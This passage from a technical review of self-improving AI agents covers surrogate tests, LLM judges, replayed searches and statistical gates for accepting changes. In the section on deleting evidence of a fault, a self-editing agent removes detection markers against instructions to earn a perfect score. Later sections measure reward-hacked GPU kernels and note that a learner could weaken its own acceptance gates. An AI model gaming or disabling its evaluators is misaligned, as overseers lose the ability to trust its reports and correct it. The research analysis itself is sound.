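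Testing on 100 tasks would reduce the chance of this mistake to under 2 percent but would take ten times as many tests. A precaution that needs no extra tests is to store the number of tests alongside each result and treat a lesson from ten tasks as provisional. The reliability of a record also depends on its type. A program that crashes five times with the same error message almost certainly has a fault, whereas a low score on ten tasks may only be bad luck.

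## Testing changes by simulation and prediction

Records cover only the changes that a system has already tried. To learn about a new change, the system normally has to run it on a full benchmark, and in many searches these tests take most of the time and money. A surrogate is a predictor or simulator that takes less time or money and replaces the full test for at least some changes. The system can use it to discard weak changes early, but can also discard good ones as a result.

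### When a cheap test is worthwhile

Suppose a system gives each of *N* candidates a cheap test that costs *c*. A fraction *s* of them pass and go on to a full test that costs *C*. The total cost is

*N*(*c* + *sC*).

Running a full test on each of 100 edits to a route planner, at $50 per test, costs $5,000. If a $1 test screens every edit first and only a fifth go on to the full test, the total falls to 100 × (1 + 0.2 × 50) = $1,100.

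If 5 of the 100 edits would help and the cheap test passes 4 of them, the cost per good edit found falls from $1,000 to $275. If it passes only one, that edit costs $1,100, and the system would have done better without the cheap test. In general, the cheap test is worthwhile if the fraction of good edits it passes is greater than *s* + *c*/*C*, which is 22 percent here.

That threshold is low because the system can replace a rejected good edit by making more. It rises when edits are expensive. If each edit costs $50 to write, the cheap test has to pass more than 61 percent of the good ones to be worthwhile. Some changes are also hard to replace. A tool that makes every later edit easier may come up only once in a run, and rejecting it also loses the improvements that would have followed.

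### Testing in stages

The simplest way to test a change with less computation is to run a small part of the full test. On SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues first tested each new agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine on 10 tasks, to check that it could still edit code. Agents that passed this check attempted 50 more. An agent attempted another 140 only if it had solved over 40 percent of the first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive.

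Testing all 80 children on 200 tasks would have taken 16,000 attempts. Of these children, 41 could still edit code, so staged testing would have taken 4,250 attempts if ten had reached the last stage. Even with staged testing, the run took about two weeks.

On Polyglot, an agent had to solve at least five of 10 tasks before the system tested it on 50. If those 10 tasks are typical, an agent that can solve half of all tasks fails this test 38 percent of the time. An agent with a true success rate of 38 percent, the score of the best agent in that run, fails 68 percent of the time. An agent that fails can still become a parent, but its low score makes that less likely.

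### Scoring an edit before it runs

A system can also estimate an edit's effect without running any tasks. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, used a linear formula with nine inputs. One input is the parent agent's success rate. The other eight come from the edit's text, which a separate model converts into 1,536 numbers that a random projection reduces to eight. To fit the formula, the system makes 96 practice edits and tests each four times on 16 tasks. The formula then stays fixed for 24 steps. At each step, the agent proposes eight edits, and the system tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

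The predictions were only weakly related to measured scores, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is 0.25, the edit predicted to be the best of eight will score about 0.36 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.42 for perfect predictions. The benefit of ranking can be measured at the first step because all eight edits then have the same parent. There, across two models and two benchmarks, the chosen edits scored 1.7 to 3.0 points higher than edits taken without ranking.

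The method didn't reduce the computation the search needed. The practice edits used about two thirds of all task evaluations on Polyglot. Darzi and colleagues also ran a search that chose parents as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does. With the same total number of evaluations, it tested 144 new agents instead of 24. In the table, HumanEval+ is a set of short programming problems, and each figure is an average of 12 runs.

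| Model and benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley selection | Predicted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

Prediction did better in all four comparisons, but the differences were small. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points. The method would save evaluations if several runs could share one formula. The experiment didn't test this because every run fitted its own formula.

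### Asking a model which agent is better

In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026), a language model compared two agents at a time by reading their code, without seeing any benchmark tasks or results. One comparison cost 4.4 cents, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6. Each new agent is compared with at most ten of the strongest existing agents, so judging it costs at most 44 cents.

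The system combines the verdicts using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent *i* a strength θᵢ and assumes that it beats agent *j* with probability

θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ).

An agent with strength 3 would therefore beat one with strength 1 in three out of four comparisons. The system finds the strengths that best fit all the wins and losses so far. It then chooses parents by their strength rank, their benchmark rank and how often they have already been parents. A promising agent can have children before its own test has finished. Running edits and tests in parallel produced most of the time savings, and the judge's rankings added some more.

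The search used o3-mini as the coding model and raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2 to 35.1 percent with the judge and to 29.8 percent without it. Further runs with the judge scored between 32.0 and 35.6 percent. The judge in these runs was GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the one it was judging. With the weaker GPT-5 mini as judge, the score was 31.6 percent, so part of the gain probably came from the stronger model's knowledge.

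The judge was most useful for choosing the final agent. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fu and colleagues ran one search with a judge and one without, then tested selected agents three times on the full benchmark.

| Agent | Score on 50 tasks during search | Average on full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 28% | 29.2% |
| Highest score, search with judge | 38% | 28.1% |
| Judge's first choice | 36% | 36.7% |
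| Highest score, search without judge | 38% | 29.2% |

The agents with the highest search scores were no better than the starting agent. In the search with a judge, the top scorer's main new feature was a program for checking the agent's answers, but it was off by default. Fifty noisy test results couldn't reveal this, but the judge detected it from the code alone.

In a test on Polyglot, the judge's rankings correlated more strongly with benchmark results when it was given complete files (0.68) than when it was given the original program and a list of changes (0.40).

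### A reviewer that improves with the agent

A fixed judge may become less useful as agents improve, because it can no longer tell the best ones apart. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) addressed this by evolving code reviewers alongside the coding agents. The search is divided into epochs. During each epoch, one fixed reviewer grades the coders' work, while new reviewers are tested on predicting which code changes people accepted or rejected in real projects. At the end of the epoch, a new reviewer replaces the current one only if it scores higher on this test.

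Grades from different reviewers aren't comparable, so when the reviewer changes, the system erases the old reviewer's grades but keeps the results of real tests. It also keeps the coders' work, so the new reviewer can grade it without the coders redoing it. Spacing out the reviewer changes limits the amount of regrading. If reviewers change after 100, 200, 400 and 800 evaluations, regrading everything at each change takes at most 1,500 evaluations in total. Regrading everything after each of the 800 evaluations would take about 320,000.

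On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, the best agent from this search solved 82.1 percent of tasks not used in the search, compared with 75.0 percent for a search without the evolving reviewer. On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7 percent with the reviewer and 69.9 percent without it, and the search with the reviewer used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

These comparisons both add a reviewer and let it evolve. A search with a fixed reviewer would show how much the evolution contributes. Edits that improved reviewing could also have improved coding directly, since 83 percent of the accepted edits on DeepSWE changed code that coders and reviewers share. In *The Red Queen hypothesis*, a University of Cambridge article about the project, the team calls the work preliminary and says that longer searches are needed.

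### Replaying earlier searches

Changes to a search strategy are especially slow to test because a rule for choosing which edits to pursue shows its effect only over a whole search, while a single edit to a route planner needs one test. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) sped up this testing in *Dream-RSI* by replaying old searches with new rules. Their system improves an exploration policy, a program that decides which attempts to continue, how many to run at once and when to stop.

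The system begins with a real search, in which a language-model agent makes attempts at a problem and the system stores each attempt with its score. The policy can start a new branch or continue an existing one from its latest attempt. In most of the experiments, each round allowed up to 10 branches of 11 attempts.

The stored search then becomes a simulator. A different policy starts with every attempt hidden and chooses which branch to follow. The simulator reveals the next stored attempt on that branch and the score it received in the real search. This requires no new attempts or tests.

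Between real searches, another agent studies these replays and rewrites the policy's code. It produces three new versions, and the system compares them with the current one by replaying every stored search at five settings, which range from low to high resource use. After four rounds, testing four versions on four stored searches at five settings takes 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 replays. The version with the best average replay score runs the next real search, which is then added to the simulator.

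The replay score rewards policies that find good results in few attempts. Suppose a stored search contains 100 attempts. One policy reaches 80 percent of the best recorded score in 20 attempts and the full score in 60. It earns

0.8 × (80/100) + 0.2 × (40/100) = 0.72.

A policy that needs 50 and 90 attempts earns 0.42. Both then lose points for any attempts they made one after another instead of in parallel.

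Dream-RSI changes its own exploration policy, but not the agent that rewrites the policy or the formula that scores it. The control was the same system with its original policy throughout, so the comparison isolates the benefit of changing the policy.

| Task | Original policy | Dream-RSI |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics program, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,587 ms, 550 attempts | 2,931 ms, 317 attempts |
| Statistics program, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2,517 ms, 3,200 attempts | 2,351 ms, 1,879 attempts |
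| Graphics-chip programs VGG16 and LayerNorm | Similar final speed | 2.43 and 1.79 times fewer attempts |
| Graphics-chip programs ConvDiv and ConvMax | Similar number of attempts | 2.09 and 1.44 times as fast |
| Sum-difference problem (higher is better) | 1.144047 | 1.145427 |
| Autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | 1.456001 | 1.456375 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.635983 | 2.635983 |

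The clearest benefit is the smaller number of attempts, although that count excludes the work of rewriting the policy. The improvement in running time is less consistent. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the statistics program was faster than the control's program on one large data set and slower on the other five. It was about 13 percent slower on average, calculated from the ratios of the running times so that every data set counts equally. By the same calculation, the statistics program was about 8 percent faster with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

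Zheng and colleagues also used Dream-RSI to improve an agent's harness, raising its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 72.5 to 80.9 percent. They ran no control for this task because they estimated that another full search would cost over $100,000.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay can reveal only attempts that the agent actually made. If a branch stopped after 11 attempts, the simulator can't show whether the twelfth would have succeeded. A replay therefore can't produce a better result than the best one already recorded. A policy can score higher by reaching that result sooner, but it gets no credit if it would have found something better.

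A replay also gives the same result every time, so a branch that failed once through bad luck fails in every replay. A real agent starting from the same point might produce a different result.

The order of attempts causes a further problem. In the real search, the agent has instructions to read all earlier proposals before making a new one, so an attempt on branch 3 may depend on an idea from branch 1. In a replay, a policy can follow branch 3 without opening branch 1 and still benefit from that idea.

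Dream-RSI always includes the current policy among the candidates, so the chosen policy never has a lower average replay score than the current one. Because of these gaps, the chosen policy can still do worse than the current one in a real search.

### Simulators that calculate new outcomes

A simulator can evaluate choices that nobody has tried if it contains rules for working out their effects. In a data center, for example, a scheduler assigns computing jobs to machines. Given a list of past jobs and each machine's capacity, a program can calculate how a different scheduler would have placed the same jobs. VentureBeat reports that AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule was tested this way, on a simulator of Google's data centers based on past workloads. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources.

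Tests on past workloads can still give wrong results if the new rule changes how people use the system. If jobs start sooner, for example, users may submit more of them, and the recorded workloads won't include those extra jobs.

When the rules are too complicated to write down, a program can learn them from data. The resulting world model predicts what will happen after an action, such as the next image from a robot's camera. An agent can practice inside the model by choosing actions and receiving predicted results. Experience replay, by contrast, repeats only events that happened.

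Errors can build up over a long simulation because each prediction starts from the previous one. If each step has a 98 percent chance of being accurate enough to continue from, only about 36 percent of 50-step simulations stay accurate to the end.

### The gap between simulation and reality in robots

Simulation is particularly attractive for robots because physical trials are slow and can cause damage. Luo and colleagues point out that restoring old software doesn't repair a damaged object. Suppose each trial costs $5 in staff time and one new control program in 100 breaks a $2,000 gripper. The average cost is then $25 per trial, $20 of it from breakages.

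But a simulator may be wrong about the events that matter. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot that mistakes a light touch for a stable hold because its model of contact is wrong. If it practices with that model, it may learn grips that work in simulation but slip in reality. They also note that a model that is more accurate overall can provide less useful practice. It could predict almost every moment of a movement correctly and still be wrong about the instant when the fingers close, which decides whether the grip holds.

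Testing on real robots doesn't remove all such errors, because an automatic check of whether an attempt succeeded can miss what its sensors don't detect. If it records a failure as a success, the robot may learn from it and repeat the faulty action.

### Why search finds a simulator's errors

A simulated score combines a candidate's real quality with the simulator's error, so choosing the highest score favors both high quality and errors that inflate the score. Suppose real gains and simulator errors follow bell curves centered on zero, with standard deviations of 2 and 4 points respectively. On average, only a fifth of the winner's apparent gain is then real.

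| Candidates tested in simulation | Winner's apparent gain | Winner's real gain | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 points | 1.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 14.5 points | 2.9 points | 11.6 points |

In this example, a larger search still finds a better candidate, but the simulator's estimate of how good that candidate is becomes less reliable.

A single serious flaw in a simulator can make a large search produce worse results than a small one. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw that adds 50 false points. A search of 10 candidates has a 1 percent chance of including such a candidate, while a search of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance. Once such a candidate wins, later candidates inherit the exploit. An improver that learns from the simulated scores may find the flaw even sooner, because rising scores can lead it there.

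Repeating the test doesn't help in this case, because the same simulator will add the same 50 false points every time. With a real benchmark, a second test often shows that a high score was luck.

Dream-RSI is less exposed to this problem because it never invents a score, but it can still select a policy that happens to suit the recorded searches. Zheng and colleagues suggest that replaying all past searches makes this less likely than replaying only the latest one. On ConvDiv, replaying all of them gave a speed of 1.90, compared with 1.59 for the latest alone. However, the version that replayed all searches also made 786 attempts, compared with 430 for the other, so extra searching could explain some of the difference.

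### Fresh tests and caution about uncertain scores

The most direct remedy is to test the winners in reality and use the results to correct the simulator. A single real test would expose the 50 false points. Dream-RSI gets new evidence in every round by running a real search with the new policy. Luo and colleagues describe a similar approach in PlayWorld, which uses new data on physical contact to correct a robot's world model before the robot practices in it again.

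The Red Queen Gödel Machine also uses a reviewer's past decisions to test later reviewers. When a reviewer is replaced, the system collects machine-made work that the reviewer had accepted and gives later reviewers credit for rejecting it. When the machine reviewed scientific papers, this produced a reviewer that was equally strict with human and AI authors. But some of the accepted work may have been good, so this could also teach reviewers to reject good work. Scoring them against human decisions as well helps limit that risk.

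Another remedy is to lower a candidate's score when the evidence for it is uncertain. Iacob and colleagues rank agents by a cautious estimate of their success rate. In the DeepSWE search, they set this estimate so that the true rate should exceed it with 95 percent probability. An agent that solves 9 of 10 tasks gets an estimate of about 64 percent, while one that solves 80 of 100 gets about 73 percent, so the second ranks higher.

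World models can use a similar penalty. A program trains several models on different samples of the data and lowers a plan's score when their predictions disagree. Suppose five models predict rewards of 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 for one plan and 2, 6, 12, 25 and 30 for another. The second plan has the higher average, 15 against 10. But after subtracting one standard deviation, the first scores 9.4 and the second 4.2. The penalty keeps the agent away from situations on which the models have little training data. It can't help if all the models make the same mistake, because their predictions then agree.

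### Blind search can use the same shortcuts

Most of these methods work regardless of where the candidates came from. In surrogate-assisted evolution, which Darzi and colleagues cite as a forerunner of their method, a program uses earlier results to predict how well new candidates will do. If the program uses the predictions only to filter mutations it has already made, the mutations remain blind.

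A blind search may even gain more from a cheap test than an informed search does, because more of its candidates are obviously bad. Suppose, as before, that a cheap test costs $1 and a full test costs $50. One in 1,000 random edits helps, compared with one in five edits from a language model. Random edits cost nothing to make, while the model's cost $1 each. The cheap test passes 90 percent of the good edits of both kinds. It also passes 1 percent of all random edits and 30 percent of all the model's edits, whose faults are harder to spot.

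| Cost per good edit | Without cheap test | With cheap test |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits | $50,000 | $1,667 |
| Language model's edits | $255 | $94 |

The language model is still much cheaper, but its advantage falls from nearly 200 times to about 18 times.

Replays help most with changes to a search strategy, because a real test of such a change requires a whole search, so they are especially useful for self-modifying systems. However, a person tuning a blind search could also replay its records to compare rules for when to abandon a branch. That would save real tests even if the search never changed the chosen rule itself.

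## Instability, noisy acceptance and misdirected improvement

A search can replace a bad route planner in the next round, but if it accepts a bad way of proposing planners, its proposals will be worse in every later round until something corrects the method. Such mistakes arise when the system judges changes too early, when small errors multiply over a long run, when a change scores well by chance, or when the score rewards the wrong thing.

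### Tuning for the next step

Rules that shrink the step size after failures work well when there is only one optimum to find, but they can trap a search in a shallow valley when a deeper one lies some distance away. As the search settles into the shallow valley, large steps mostly fail, so the rule makes the steps smaller. If the chance of jumping to the deeper valley starts at 1 percent and halves in every generation, the chance of ever making the jump stays below 2 percent, however long the search runs. With a constant chance of 1 percent per generation, the search would almost certainly make the jump within 500 generations.

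In 2001 Günter Rudolph proved that a simple evolution strategy that adapts its own step size has some probability of staying at the wrong optimum forever, a failure called premature convergence. One remedy is to set a minimum step size, though this limits the final precision. Another is to restart from a new point with large steps, which takes more tests.

Evolution can also set mutation rates too low. In 2008 Jeff Clune and colleagues studied populations of self-copying computer programs. They measured which fixed mutation rate led to the most progress over a long run, then let the rate evolve. When progress required passing through worse versions first, the evolved rates ended up well below the best fixed rate. On a problem without such setbacks, the evolved rates came close to the best fixed rate.

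Mutations do harm at once, but their benefits may take many generations to appear. Suppose nine in ten mutants die, and one lineage mutates 10 percent of its offspring while another mutates 1 percent. The first loses 9 percent of its offspring each generation and the second loses 0.9 percent. If they start out equal, the second outnumbers the first by about 70 to 1 after 50 generations. The first may disappear before it produces the rare mutation that would have justified its higher rate.

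For a similar reason, a learning rate chosen for its early results can be a poor choice in the long run. When gradients are noisy, a low rate reduces the error quickly by damping the noise, but it slows later progress. In an invented example, training starts with 100 units of error, apart from the error caused by noise. A high rate halves those 100 units every 100 steps but leaves 10 units of error from noise. A low rate leaves only 1 unit from noise but takes 1,000 steps to halve the initial 100.

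| Learning rate | Error after 10 steps | Error after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| High | 103 | 13 |
| Low | 100 | 72 |

A program that compares learning rates after 10 steps selects a low one, and repeating the comparison gives the same result. In 2018 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues found this short-horizon bias in both a simple mathematical model and neural networks. The chosen rates were far too low for a full training run.

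These results predate agents built on language models, and some recent systems are less short-sighted. The Huxley-Gödel Machine counts the results of an agent's descendants. Zhang and colleagues designed the Darwin Gödel Machine to keep weaker agents as possible parents, because a search guided by test results can get stuck when every small change looks worse. Still, neither approach can measure how useful a new agent's descendants will be before any exist.

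### Gradients that explode

Judging an update rule over a longer run reduces short-horizon bias but makes meta-gradients less reliable, because the effect of a change to the rule passes through more updates. Suppose each update increases a small difference in the weights by 10 percent. The difference is 2.6 times as large after 10 updates and about 13,800 times as large after 100. A tiny change to the rule can then produce a very different result. The meta-gradient is still correct for an infinitely small change, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a change large enough to be useful.

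Luke Metz and colleagues documented this problem in learned optimizers in 2019. They repaired this informed method with random perturbations, averaging the results over many slightly altered copies of the optimizer to smooth out the erratic changes. They estimated the gradient of this average in two ways and gave more weight to whichever estimate varied less. One was an evolution strategy, which needs only each copy's score and so doesn't multiply derivatives through the updates.

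Exploding gradients no longer prevent researchers from finding strong update rules, as Oh and colleagues showed in 2025 when they discovered Disco103 with meta-gradients. Agents that edit their own code avoid this problem, but a single edit can disable them, as happened to about half the children in the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench. Checking that each child can still edit code catches a broken one immediately, but it can't detect one that has become slightly worse at making improvements.

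### How luck passes for progress

Suppose a system makes 80 versions of an agent, and none of the changes has any effect. Every version has a true success rate of 50 percent, and the system tests each one on 50 independent tasks. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5/50) = 0.071,

or about 7 percentage points. Any one score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of 80 is almost certain to be too high. On average, it is about 2.4 standard errors above the true rate. The best-looking version therefore seems to solve 67 percent of tasks, a gain of 17 points when nothing has improved. If the system tested the versions one after another, the record would typically rise about three times, which would look like steady progress on a chart.

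A lucky record also blocks real improvements. If the next change raises the true success rate to 60 percent, the new version has only about a 16 percent chance of beating a record of 67 percent on 50 tasks. If the system instead retests the current version alongside the new one, the old luck no longer counts, and the new version's chance of acceptance rises to about 82 percent. However, a change with no effect would then pass 46 percent of the time, because the system accepts any higher score, including one due to luck.

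The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of test tasks. With 800 tasks per version instead of 50, the best-scoring of the 80 versions would still look about 4 points better than it is.

Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single noisy comparison can derail a run of AIDE², because a falsely accepted agent becomes the version that the next steps edit. To guard against lucky scores when choosing among its solutions, the final agent from their main run penalized each one according to its distance from the median of the top scores. If the penalty were half that distance, for example, top scores of 90, 80 and 70 would become 85, 80 and 65, leaving the order unchanged. When the researchers replayed the rule on past runs, it never changed which solution the agent selected.

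### Proof, benchmark gains and error budgets

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, avoids this problem by requiring a proof. Its utility measures how well it achieves its goal, and it rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite has a higher expected utility than continuing unchanged. Continuing includes searching for further proofs, so a rewrite has to be better than waiting for a better one. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

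The proof can handle chance with probabilities, but it needs a correct mathematical description of the machine and its environment, which is very hard to obtain for a language-model agent. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a testing tool that suits one setup but confuses an agent that works differently. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, also conclude that improvement is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can correctly judge every possible rewrite. A Gödel machine could still prove that particular rewrites help, but it would have to pass over any useful rewrite whose benefit it can't prove.

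The simplest alternative is to accept any change that raises a benchmark score. This is quick, but it also accepts changes that scored higher by luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine is less vulnerable to this because a lucky score makes an agent more likely to become a parent but doesn't remove its rivals from the archive.

A statistical gate accepts a change only if the evidence for it is strong enough. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, describe a gate that limits the risk over an entire run. The user sets a total error budget δ, and the gate allows attempt *k* an error probability of

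αₖ = δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)].

With a budget of 5 percent, the first attempt gets 2.5 percent, the second 0.83 percent and the tenth 0.045 percent. These amounts never add up to more than 5 percent, however many attempts follow. The probability of ever accepting a change that doesn't help is therefore at most 5 percent, provided each test keeps to its own limit. The system must also choose the candidate before it collects the evidence for this final test.

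The gate can weigh the evidence like a bet, starting with a stake of 1 and running the old and new versions on the same tasks. The stake grows by half when only the new version succeeds, halves when only the old one succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. A stake of 40 is therefore enough for the first attempt, which has a limit of 2.5 percent, but the tenth attempt needs 2,200. Even with no losses, the new version would need 10 wins to pass on the first attempt and 19 on the tenth.

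Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a numerical method for calculating areas under curves. Only the number of intervals changed, so they could calculate the true effect of every change. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each.

| Acceptance rule | Runs with a false acceptance | Final success rate | Paired comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better in a short test of eight comparisons | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
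| Also passes a separate 5% test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Also passes under a shared 5% budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |

Confirmation prevented false acceptances but took eight to nine times as many comparisons and raised the final success rate by only about 2 points. The shared budget did no better than a separate 5 percent test for each change. With a stricter accuracy target, the short test made no errors, so the gate used about three times as many comparisons for the same result.

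Strict gates also reject useful changes. Wu and colleagues considered a change that wins 55 percent of comparisons and loses 45 percent, with at most 512 comparisons. They calculated that it has a 29 percent chance of passing a 5 percent test, but less than a 5 percent chance of passing on the tenth attempt under the shared budget. In simulations with such changes, the shared budget produced fewer false acceptances than separate tests but lower final performance. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, which do little direct harm.

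They also tried the gate on a real image classifier. The first change, a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by 11.9 points on the confirmation images, and the gate accepted it. A second reduction looked 0.43 points better during development but was 0.016 points worse in confirmation, so the gate rejected it. These two decisions show that the procedure works in practice, but not how often it errs. Wu and colleagues now treat their earlier, longer learning runs as exploratory because those runs don't establish that the accepted changes met the gate's standard.

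### How acceptance rules compare on agents

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared several rules on agents that revise their own harnesses. The experiments used two language models and three benchmarks, which covered questions that need several documents, reading with arithmetic, and programming. Each of the six combinations of model and benchmark had five runs of 30 rounds. The rules used a pool of 200 examples, and another 300 were used only to measure the results. The table averages the six combinations.

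| Acceptance rule | Final gain | Accepted changes that didn't help | Largest drop during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 23.6 points | 45.6% | 4.96 points |
| PACE, which tests each change separately | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 0.01 points |
| Shared error budget, first version | 0 points | 0% | 0 points |
| Shared error budget, second version | 2.8 points | 0% | 0 points |
| TRUST, the new rule | 24.8 points | 2.8% | 0.05 points |

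The two versions of Wu and colleagues' gate accepted a total of three changes across all runs. They made no errors but prevented nearly all improvement.

TRUST limits the expected share of bad changes among those it accepts, rather than the probability of accepting even one. In these experiments, the limit was 30 percent, and a change counted as bad only if it lowered the true score by at least 10 points. Each acceptance relaxes the standard for later tests, because one more error would be a smaller share of the total. A language model uses the record of earlier rounds to assign more of the error budget to promising changes. If it assigns the budget poorly, the limit still holds, but TRUST may reject good changes.

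The results depend partly on how the rule treats reused examples. An improver that has seen which examples went wrong can produce changes that suit those examples and little else, so TRUST requires stronger evidence from examples it has used before. In one of the six combinations, 23 percent of accepted changes didn't help when this correction was off, and that share fell to zero when it was strong. But the gain was largest with a weak correction, and how to choose the right strength in advance remains unsolved.

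Under the simple rule of accepting any higher score, almost half of the accepted changes didn't help. The rule's average final gain was still only 1.2 points below TRUST's, and it had the largest gain in two of the six combinations. Most of the harmful changes must have been small or later outweighed by good ones. The stricter rules have a clearer advantage in stability, since they avoided the drops of around 5 points that occurred under the simple rule. With five runs per combination, differences of a point or two in the final gain are uncertain.

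### When a changing learner can still generalize

Even a careful test becomes less informative if the system can become flexible enough to fit any set of examples. Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a family of predictors by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples for which the family can match every possible pattern of yes-or-no labels. A rule that divides a line at one point can match any labels on two points but can't match yes, no, yes on three, so its VC dimension is 2. If the rule can switch up to *d* times along the line, as the sign of a polynomial of degree *d* can, its VC dimension is *d* + 1.

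Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, apply this measure to learners that modify themselves. They ask when such a learner keeps a standard guarantee that, with enough examples, it will probably come close to the best predictor available, and that the number of examples needed doesn't depend on where the data come from. Their theorem is that the learner keeps this guarantee as it modifies itself if and only if the set of all predictors it could reach has a finite VC dimension.

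Under the theorem, if the VC dimension of everything the learner can reach is at most *K*, then with *m* examples, the measured and true error rates differ by at most about √(*K*/*m*), ignoring constants and a term for the level of confidence. With 1,000 examples, this bound is 0.1 when *K* is 10. When *K* is 1,000, the bound is 1, which is useless because error rates always lie between 0 and 1. If the VC dimension of the reachable set has no finite limit, then for any number of examples, the learner could reach predictors flexible enough to fit them whatever their labels, so a perfect score on those examples would not guarantee accuracy on new ones.

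The limit on VC dimension has to apply to all the families the learner can reach, taken together. A family that contains a single fixed predictor has a VC dimension of zero, because the predictor can't change its answers to match different labels. But a learner that can move freely among all such families can reach every possible predictor, and checking each new family separately would miss this.

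Changing the update rule preserves the guarantee if the set of reachable predictors stays the same and the learner still finds the one that best fits its examples. Once the reachable set is unlimited, no update rule can restore the guarantee.

Wang and colleagues propose a rule with two gates. The first requires a change to lower the measured error by more than 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error. It counts twice because the measured error may be too high before the change and too low after it, which leaves τ as real improvement. The second gate rejects any change that would take the learner outside a set of predictors with limited flexibility, chosen before testing begins. The same test examples can then be used to judge many changes, because ε applies to every predictor in the set at once.

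The margin also limits how many changes the learner can accept. If the initial error rate is 50 percent, the lowest possible is 10 percent and τ is 2 percentage points, the learner can accept at most 20 changes.

These guarantees depend on the gates staying in place. A learner that can edit the gates might weaken the limit on flexibility because doing so would raise its score. Either someone outside the learner has to protect the gates, or the learner has to prove that any change to them keeps the same limit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the second option only moves the problem up a level.

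The theorem describes the worst case. Large neural networks often generalize much better than their VC dimension would suggest, so losing the guarantee doesn't mean a learner will fail. The proof also assumes that examples are drawn independently from one unchanging source, which is not true of an agent that chooses its own tasks. There is no standard way to calculate the VC dimension of everything a code-editing agent could become. For current agents, the theorem mainly shows that rising scores on a fixed benchmark are not enough to establish general improvement.

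### Deleting the evidence of a fault

More evidence doesn't help when a system improves the wrong thing. In a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce invented tool use, such as an agent writing that its code has passed tests it never ran. The researchers used markers in the record of the agent's work to detect such claims. One descendant removed the markers, although the instructions prohibited this, so the detector found no invented tool use and gave the agent a perfect score.

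A single example shows that this kind of reward hacking can happen in a self-editing agent, but not how often. It also doesn't show that the agent intended to deceive anyone. The search produced the change, and the evaluator rewarded it. The score alone would not have revealed the problem, which the researchers found by examining what the agent had changed.

A statistical gate would have accepted the change, because the agent scored higher without the markers and 1,000 tests would only have confirmed this. Wu and colleagues state that an error budget can't correct a wrong objective or an evaluator that has changed. They keep the evaluator, the confirmation data and the error-budget record outside the code that the system can edit. The markers would also need protection here, because the detector depended on them.

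### Less reward hacking without a direct reward

AIDE² is an example in the other direction. Srikanth and colleagues tested its agents on writing kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Each agent tried to make its kernels run fast in isolation. The researchers then inserted the kernels into programs that train neural networks, to see how much of the speed remained.

They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in isolation but then crashed during training or kept less than half of that speedup. For example, a kernel that is three times as fast in isolation but only 1.2 times as fast in training would count. They tested 38 combinations of kernel and training program and averaged the speeds over three runs.

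| Agent | Share counted as reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| After step 47 | 39% |
| After step 85 | 32% |
| Human-built agent | 39% |

The fall from 55 to 32 percent is a change from 21 combinations to 12. That is probably more than chance, though kernels of the same type may succeed or fail together. The advantage over the human-built agent is only three combinations, too few to mean much.

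Some of these cases may not exploit a flaw in the test. A kernel may be tuned to the test conditions and work badly elsewhere. The reward hacking rate also falls if an agent fails to speed up a kernel even in isolation, since that kernel can't count as reward hacking. Kernels that kept their speed in training would be more direct evidence of better engineering.

The search never used kernel tasks or measured reward hacking, so it didn't select for this result directly. It may have done so indirectly by favoring more robust habits in general, because an agent that exploits the visible scores tends to do worse on the hidden data that AIDE² uses for grading. The final agent also tells its language model that hidden data will determine the score and that it should prefer solutions likely to work on new data. Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which rewrites lowered the rate. Repeating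 the kernel test without that instruction would help show whether it contributed.

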